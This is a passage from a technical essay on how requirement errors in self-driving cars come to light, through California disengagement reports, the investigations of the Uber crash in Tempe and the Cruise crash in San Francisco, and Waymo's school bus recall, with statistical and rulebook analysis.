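These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never a count of requirement errors. The closest label is "design bug", for a situation the car "was not designed to handle", and the researchers grouped it with machine-learning faults. They treated outside influences, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, as perception problems. A case where the car detected the fire engine but had no rule for it could therefore be counted as a perception problem. The case of the creeping car could be counted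 the same way, because the researchers labelled the phrase "recklessly behaving road user" as an outside influence.

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, made a more useful distinction between faults, where something breaks, and functional insufficiencies, where the system falls short without anything breaking. Among more than 2,500 disengagements in the DMV's 2021 report, insufficiencies were five times as common as faults. Because the written descriptions were often ambiguous, the researchers also watched more than ten hours of public test videos, many of which showed the car's display alongside the road. By comparing the display with the road, they found 71 scenarios in which the software's perception of the road or its plan was wrong. They judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or other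 hazard if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

They sorted the errors into 16 types, based on whether each error concerned the car's model of its surroundings, its motion plan, traffic rules or the operational design domain. Errors in the model of the surroundings and in the motion plan were the most common. The creeping car fits one type well, the "counter-intuitive motion plan", which can confuse other road users and cause a collision.

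The five-to-one ratio shows that a search for broken parts would miss most of the problems, but not how many of the missed problems were requirement errors. ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and of performance. Fu and colleagues classified visible outputs instead, because tracing a root cause requires details of the hardware and software that outsiders lack. A missed pedestrian is probably a performance problem, but an unsafe planned path could be either.

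Simulation can help narrow down the cause of a failure. Fu and colleagues ran three driving programs through identical simulated traffic. Baidu's Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected a crossing cyclist only after the cyclist had cleared the car's route, whereas Autoware.Auto detected the same cyclist earlier. This comparison suggests that the fault lies in Apollo's perception rather than in a rule about cyclists.

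### Why the counts mislead

Companies had to decide for themselves what counted as a failure and when safety required a takeover. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, conclude that the definition of a disengagement was too imprecise for uniform or complete reporting. Banerjee and colleagues suspected underreporting but could not estimate its extent. Some entries were plainly unreliable. Volkswagen, for example, reported a reaction time of nearly four hours for one test driver.

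The companies also drove on different roads and tested different things. In the last year that Banerjee and colleagues studied, Waymo drove about 5,200 miles per disengagement and Bosch about 0.7. Bosch classed all its disengagements as planned tests, so comparing the two figures is almost useless for judging which car was safer. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

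People compared companies' disengagement reports anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* charted the 2016 disengagements, and Waymo (2017) pointed to its own report as a sign of progress. These comparisons gave companies a commercial reason to report few disengagements. They also worked against the purpose of testing, because a driver who takes over at the first doubt gives engineers more incidents to replay but makes the company look worse. According to Consumer Watchdog, Google's early report stressed that the aim was to learn about the software rather than to minimise disengagements.

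Disengagement data also became sparser as the technology matured. A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, and a company no longer had to report disengagements once it moved from testing to commercial deployment. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reporting requirement to deployed cars, but the exemption was still in place in February 2026.

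### The 2026 reform and the case for the old reports

California abolished disengagement reporting in new rules that, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA – Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took effect on 28 April 2026. Companies had opposed plans to expand the reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted their argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with safety. The DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation" of automated driving, but the rule's text covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safety.

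Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with a driver must now report every month each time the driver took over because of a system failure. The order defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, including degraded performance. Companies must report every such takeover, even if the car came to no harm in their simulations. The reporting became compulsory in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect.

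Several other reports supplement this one. Companies testing driverless cars must report each immobilisation, including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Whether or not the test car has a driver, companies must report hard braking on faster roads and what triggered it. They must also pass on police notices of traffic violations and send the state the crash reports they file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In February 2026, the DMV planned to also require reports of system failures and immobilisations from deployed cars, which would close part of the old reporting gap.

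Some requirement errors should be easier to find in these reports. A requirement that a car stop in any uncertain situation will show up as an immobilisation, and a threshold that makes it brake for harmless objects may show up as hard braking. But a faulty requirement can lead to a takeover without any malfunction. If the driver behind the creeping Waymo had stopped in time and the test driver had taken over as a precaution, the old reporting rule would have required a report. The new rules probably would not, though a company could read "degraded" performance broadly enough to include it.

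Crashes are too rare to fill that gap. The reports that Banerjee and colleagues studied contain about 127 disengagements for every accident, and the researchers knew of no other public data on the failures of automated cars. In Google's simulations, ten of the 69 disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over, and Google held its own software responsible for those ten. That is a high proportion for anyone looking for errors, although the DMV is right that many takeovers prevent nothing, since 56 of the 69 would have ended without contact. Chen and Shladover cite a higher estimate from a study of events leading up to crashes, in which 68% of disengagements averted an imminent collision.

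Mishra (2026) reports for Reuters that companies must complete 50,000 test miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, in each phase of testing. A company that wants to extend its driverless testing to new areas must also submit the previous year's system failures with its application, so it still has a commercial reason to minimize the number of events it classifies as system failures.

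The old disengagement counts were a poor measure of safety, which justified ending their use to rank companies but didn't justify ending the collection of incidents. The new rules let the DMV demand up to 30 seconds of data from before a system failure, including the car's commands and camera footage showing what it was tracking. If the DMV had kept requiring reports of safety takeovers and applied this power to them, investigators could have checked whether the car had detected the hazard and what it was about to do.

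## Crash investigations in Tempe and San Francisco

Crash investigations sometimes make the rules in an autonomous car's software public. After a crash, the authorities can examine the damage and injuries and demand the car's log, whereas after a takeover during a road test, engineers have at most a simulated crash to study. Two American crashes led to unusually full accounts. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car had hit her.

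### From a crash report to a rule

In the United States, the record of a crash usually starts with a report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, it must also report within five days if a vehicle was towed away. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something,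 or if no other vehicle was involved.

Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's own follow-up often came several days later anyway, so the longer deadline does little to hinder investigators. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amended order for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make it a regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and rejects a proposal to include near misses because of the extra work for companies.

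NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and a recall can follow, as it did for Cruise and Waymo. The reports are less useful to outsiders looking for requirement errors, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential two of the most informative entries, the narrative and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

Investigators need a car's log to find out which rule it was following. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a playback of the sensor data and a record of what the software had detected, predicted and planned. The investigators checked the log against data from the Volvo's own recorders. Local police worked out that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road.

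Investigators can use a log and a reconstruction to ask how the vehicle would have responded to the same sensor readings under a different rule. If the different rule would have prevented the harm, the original rule may contain a requirement error.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system still in development. One operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, about 115 m from the nearest crosswalk. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The table summarizes the NTSB's published timeline.

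| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
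| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the past positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. So for about four seconds, none of its predictions put Herzberg in front of the car, although her successive positions showed her crossing the road.

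Uber's software also only assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, if they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But it added that the software might have predicted a crossing from the woman's speed and direction if it had continually labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

Pedestrians were not unusual there. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along the stretch, though a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers.

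### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay, the car braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

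Under this rule, a slightly more dangerous situation could lead to far less braking. Ignoring the jerk limit, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 28.6 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the obstacle is 29 m away, the car brakes and stops in time. If the obstacle is 28 m away, the situation counts as an emergency. The car covers 20 m during the delay, can't stop in the remaining 8 m, and hits the obstacle at close to its original speed. If it had braked at once, it would have hit the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 28) ≈ 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h.

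In Tempe, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began, based on its logged speeds. It was travelling at 19.3 m/s and already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn. It hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 31 mph. That speed is still high largely because the jerk limit allowed braking to build up only slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes and the chance that a slower car would have given her time to get clear.

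The Volvo's own emergency braking followed a different rule, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that this was because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no priority order for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to pass, and in the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

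By December 2018, Uber had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. At that distance, braking at less than 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop the car. Uber ran this test itself, and because the software also contained other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of any one rule.

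### What failed in Tempe

The braking delay was a requirement error, at least in its effect on the severity of the impact. The car behaved as Uber had designed it to, and an immediate hard stop would have reduced its speed. Uber never published the rule, but the NTSB describes it in detail, so this finding doesn't depend on inferring the rule from the car's movements.

The delay also relied on the environment assumption that an attentive operator would step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber could have checked its assumption with the camera facing the operator, but it rarely reviewed how operators behaved. It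 had also removed the second operator from each car.

Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path because of errors in both perception and requirements. The perception system kept changing her label, and a stable "pedestrian" label might have produced a correct prediction even under Uber's rules. But those rules also made the software discard her past positions whenever the label changed, so it lost information about her movement. If it had kept them, it could have detected that she was crossing even while the labels were changing. Either fix might have prevented the crash. The NTSB also gives the missing provision for jaywalkers as a reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian. If so, a requirement error contributed to the perception failure too.

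### The San Francisco crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline of a crash involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis. The timeline draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but the safety of the cars was outside their scope. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so the findings against Cruise are more persuasive than those that excuse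 it.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

She entered that lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, about 6.5 m ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking then. It sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It set off again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It then stopped because its software detected wheel slip, caused by her body, and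 switched to a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Before the first impact, while the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule. The prediction was correct, since she left the lane in time. If Cruise's requirement was only to avoid being in the same place as a pedestrian, the car met it and the requirement was too weak. Cruise did not publish the requirement, so this explanation is an inference.

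The software also had no provision for a crash between two other road users. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor.

### Pulling over or staying put

Cruise reported the defect to NHTSA as recall 23E-086, which covered 950 cars. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company explains that its "Collision Detection Subsystem" both detected a collision and chose the car's response. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

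On 2 October, the subsystem classed the impact as lateral, meaning on the side, and made the car pull over. Koopman traces the mistake to the subsystem's reliance on tracking data from just before the collision, as the software had tracked the woman only intermittently since the Nissan hit her. She was also so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. One side camera had her legs in view throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

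Cruise wrote that pulling over was "not the desired post-collision response" when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Judged against that requirement, the car failed because its perception was faulty. If it had classified the impact correctly, it would presumably have stayed put and not dragged the pedestrian.

The rule for choosing a response was also at fault. It used the location of the impact as a stand-in for whether anyone was under the car. Even when the software correctly classifies a side impact, someone can be under the car, such as a cyclist who rode into it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) criticizes any rule that moves a car after an impact that may have involved a pedestrian. The software had braked for an unidentified object because it was programmed to assume that such an object might be a person, but it did not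 apply the same assumption when deciding whether to move again.

The two possible mistakes have very different costs. If nobody is under the car and it stays put, it blocks a lane. If someone is under it and it moves, it may maim or kill them. Let *p* be the probability that someone is underneath, *H* the harm of moving in that case and *B* the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

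$$pH < B, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{B}{H}$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. That probability could hardly have been so low just after the car hit something it had presumed to be a person.

Cruise's remedy was a software update to the same subsystem. Cruise stated that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Because the subsystem both classified impacts and chose the response, the recall report does not establish whether Cruise improved the classification, changed the response rule, or both.

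### Waiting for remote confirmation

Koopman proposes that after a collision with a possible pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote operator to confirm that it may move. Cruise had most of what it needed to follow this rule. Its car requested remote assistance after the impact but started to pull over without waiting for an answer. Contractors in Arizona were connected within five seconds of the impact, little more than three seconds after the car had stopped, but by then it was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel's report quotes a description of them seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps.

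A waiting rule would have kept the car still until the contractors answered, despite the mistaken "lateral" label. The contractors might still have made the wrong decision, especially since the first video clip they received showed only the collision, but they would at least have had reason to suspect that someone was under the car. The rule would also work if the data link failed, because a car that gets no answer stays where it is.

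Stopped robotaxis had been blocking San Francisco's streets and hindering fire crews, which is the argument against waiting. Koopman suspects that criticism of these stoppages led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, though the published reports give no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman agrees that a car should normally clear the lane quickly, but thinks a brief wait after a collision is worth the disruption. The timings support this view, since contacting a person would have taken only seconds.

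The dragging, like the missed prediction in Tempe, involved failures of both specification and performance. Correct perception would have prevented it under Cruise's existing rule, and a rule requiring the car to wait would probably have prevented it despite the faulty perception. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. That finding fits ISO 21448's category of functional insufficiency, but it does not establish how much the specification and performance each contributed.

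Cruise did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian in the one-day and ten-day reports it filed under the Standing General Order as it then stood. A reader of those reports would have seen only a crash in which a Nissan threw a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi that braked hard. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. The current order requires an updated report when there is materially new information about what happened.

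NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October 2023, after two crash reports involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five involved a collision and three an injury. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's shutdown. The conflicts outnumbered the collisions by more than 200 to one, so they could have provided far more evidence of how the cars behaved around pedestrians. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report conflicts that involve no contact.

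### How many miles it takes to find a rare error

After three weeks of searching its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the subsystem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For comparison, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a fatality rate for human driving that, at an average speed of 30 mph, equals one death per 30 million miles.

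Suppose such events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which an event-free run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company therefore needs 30 million miles without an event to rule out a rate of one per 10 million miles, and 300 million to rule out one per 100 million. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the required totals become 47 million and 470 million miles.

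The same formula gives the chance that a test programme would encounter the error at least once:

| Miles driven | Chance at one per 10 million miles | Chance at one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 9 million | 59% | 9% |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

The second row is roughly the total that the California DMV reported in 2026 for all permit holders combined. Even if all those cars had run Cruise's software, the error could easily have gone unnoticed. If the 950 recalled cars had each driven 100 miles a day, they would have needed about ten and a half months to cover 30 million miles and more than eight and a half years to cover 300 million. Supervised testing is even less likely to reveal the full sequence, because a safety driver would probably stop the car from moving off.

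Uber's experience in Tempe shows that uneventful mileage is weak evidence of safety. Its fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Company records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the software had never changed, 50,000 such trips would have shown only that the rate was below about one pedestrian collision per 17,000 trips. The missing provision for jaywalkers was an obvious gap, but attentive operators could have hidden it by braking when necessary, in which case the evidence would have been in the disengagement logs.

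### What scenario-based analysis could have found

The rate of a rare failure is the rate at which a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the chance that the car then does the wrong thing. If a collision left someone under a car once every 5 million miles, and the car pulled over in half of those cases, it would drag someone once every 10 million miles. In scenario-based testing, testers create the situation instead of accumulating miles until it arises, so they measure only the chance of the wrong response.

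That takes far fewer trials. If engineers staged 29 collisions with a dummy and saw no wrong response, they could be 95% confident that the chance of a wrong response was below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the software pulled over half the time, five trials would have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. The result would apply only to the positions and conditions they staged.

Someone has to think of a scenario before a requirement can be checked against it. Cruise staff called the events of 2 October "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a pedestrian being hit and thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. That argument is easier to make in hindsight, and few engineers would have written down the exact sequence with the Nissan. A review of the pull-over rule didn't need that sequence, though, because it could have started from the places where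 a person might be after any collision, including under the car. Cruise's own description of the defect is just as general and doesn't depend on a second vehicle.

A simulation could still have missed the error, because with ideal sensors like those in Volvo's study, the simulated car would have classed the impact correctly and stayed put. To reveal the error, the simulator would have had to reproduce the lidar's blind spot close to the car, or the engineers would have had to deliberately feed in a wrong label. Engineers hardly need a simulator to consider the effects of a wrong label. If the software mistakes a side impact for a frontal one, the car may block a lane, whereas the opposite mistake can make it drag someone. Similarly, an engineer at Uber could have asked what its software would predict for a person whose label changed every half-second. Under the rules that the NTSB describes,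 the software would keep losing track of the person's movement.

Regulators may eventually require some tests of this kind. NHTSA plans to seek comment on how to assess automated driving systems, according to the federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that companies would have to demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. These tests would catch an error like Cruise's only if they covered what a car does after a collision.

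## Fleet monitoring and recalls of Waymo's robotaxis

A robotaxi company with enough cars on the road can find a rare error before anyone is hurt, as long as someone notices the odd behaviour and traces it to a rule. In October 2025, Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had cars covering about two million miles a week. Cruise estimated that the error in its collision software would occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's mileage, an error that rare would occur about once every five to fifty weeks.

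Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recall reports on five defects, which concerned school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Waymo linked only the hand-signal defect to a collision. A manufacturer has to describe the defect and the remedy in such a report, so outsiders can learn something about a rule the company has never published.

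### From an odd event to a recall

The process usually starts with field monitoring, in which Waymo checks what its cars did on the road. If something looks wrong, engineers search for the cause, and a Field Safety Committee chooses the immediate response. It can order a hotfix (a software change released outside the normal schedule) or restrict where and when the cars drive. A separate Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall, and Waymo then files its report with NHTSA. If the remedy seems inadequate, NHTSA can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

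In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports 25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026), Waymo described the steps for three of the defects.

| Defect | First event listed | First fix or restriction | Recall decision | Report filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
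| Freeway construction (26E035) | 11 April 2026 | On or after 20 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |

Waymo's first response took 44 days for school buses and less than a day for floods. Restricting the cars is quicker than rewriting their software, and a car driving into floodwater is an obvious failure. The school bus defect showed up as a rise in the rate of events, which takes longer to notice.

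The term "recall" is slightly misleading here, because Waymo owns every affected car and updates the software itself, without owners having to take cars to a garage. When Waymo filed the school bus report, all 3,067 cars had already been running the new software for more than three weeks. The filing matters mainly because the regulator and the public can learn from it what went wrong.

### Two rules for a stopped school bus

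When a school bus in Texas stops and shows its stop signals, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the way. Earlier versions were also designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles but did not behave this way.

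Waymo has not published the two rules, but its description is detailed enough to reconstruct them roughly in signal temporal logic. Let *s* mean that the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, *v* the car's speed, and *b* that the software judges the car to be impeding a priority vehicle. The first rule is that a car that has stopped for the bus stays stopped until the signals end:

$$G\big((s \wedge v = 0) \rightarrow (v = 0)\;U\;\neg s\big)$$

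The second is that a car in the way of a priority vehicle gets out of the way within, say, five seconds:

$$G\big(b \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,\neg b\big)$$

If the signals will last another 20 seconds and *b* stays true while the car stands there, no movement of the car satisfies both rules. The software therefore needs a priority order for the rules.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced a notation for such orders in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In a rulebook, each rule *r* gives every possible trajectory *x* a number *r*(*x*) that measures how badly *x* breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, wherever *x* does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one:

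$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r\,\big[\,r(x) > r(y) \Rightarrow \exists\, r' > r :\; r'(x) < r'(y)\,\big]$$

If the ranking is complete, the highest-ranked rule decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie, as in alphabetical order.

For the school bus, let $r_{\text{bus}}$ be the number of seconds the car spends moving while the signals are active, and $r_{\text{way}}$ the number of seconds it spends in a priority vehicle's way, according to the software. The car can wait for 20 seconds, or it can drive past the bus in 4 seconds and be out of the way after 1 second. The table gives each option's values as ($r_{\text{bus}}$, $r_{\text{way}}$).

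| Software's prediction | Waiting | Passing | Choice if the bus rule ranks first | Choice if clearing the way ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car is not in the way | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | Wait | Wait |
| Car is in the way | (0, 20) | (4, 1) | Wait | Pass |

The two orders lead to different actions only in the second row. As long as the software predicted that a waiting car was not in anyone's way, both orders produced the same behaviour, so driving could not have shown which one the car had. The new prediction method put cars in the situation described in the second row, where the wrong order sends them past the bus.

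A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. It would then not rank the two options in the second row, even as equal, and some other part of the software would have to choose between them. Waymo told NHTSA that the remedied software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying put for a school bus. This implies that the old software did prioritize moving in these cases, but the engineers may never have compared the two rules or deliberately chosen that order.

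Other planning software weights the violations and adds them up instead of ranking the rules, and Waymo doesn't specify which approach it uses. Suppose one second of moving past the bus counts ten times as much as one second of being in the way. Four seconds of passing and one second in the way then give a total of 4 × 10 + 1 = 41, so the car waits if it predicts a stop shorter than 41 seconds and drives past if it predicts a longer one. This error would show up mostly at stops where many children board.

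The priority order was a requirement error, although the prediction was probably often wrong too. A school bus with its stop arm out is not usually trying to leave, so an accurate prediction would have prevented many of these incidents under the old order. But the defect also applied to other priority vehicles. If a city bus really is stuck behind the waiting car, *b* is true, and a car that ranks clearing the way first will pass the school bus even if its prediction is correct.

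The second rule depends on *b*, the software's estimate of whether the car is in the way. When Waymo changed how the software makes that estimate, it also changed when the rule applied, even though the rule's wording stayed the same. Engineers who alter a prediction module therefore need to retest every rule that uses its output, including rules that have caused no trouble for years.

### Television footage and school bus cameras

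On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the defect. NHTSA describes an event in Atlanta on the same day, in which a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. These may be the same event, although Waymo describes its car as only slowing, not stopping.

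The Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that September, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. The car had not touched anyone, so Waymo did not have to report the incident under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. NHTSA based its evaluation on one incident but considered earlier ones likely because the fleet drove so many miles.

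Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. The Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions to NHTSA. All 12 citations were for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. In its chronology, Waymo credits field monitoring and does not mention the television footage or NHTSA's inquiry, so it is unclear how much the outside attention sped up the fix.

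Much of the outside evidence came from Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says Austin stands out because its buses have cameras that automatically record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. In Atlanta, someone had to see the car and report it.

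A camera on the bus can also catch violations that the car's own log doesn't flag, because the camera doesn't depend on the car's software. If that software misclassifies the bus's signals as off, it is unlikely to flag the incident as a violation, so a company that searches its logs only for flagged violations would miss these perception failures.

### A dispute about whether to stop

The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a repost of a news report, says that at least five of Austin's violations happened after Waymo said it had issued an update. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout took until 17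 November. The district says another incident happened on 1 December, after the rollout had finished, so the old software can't explain it.

Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations that school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But there are also far more human drivers than Waymo cars. If Waymo's cars committed 20 out of 5,000 violations, for example, they did worse than average unless they made up at least one in 250 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

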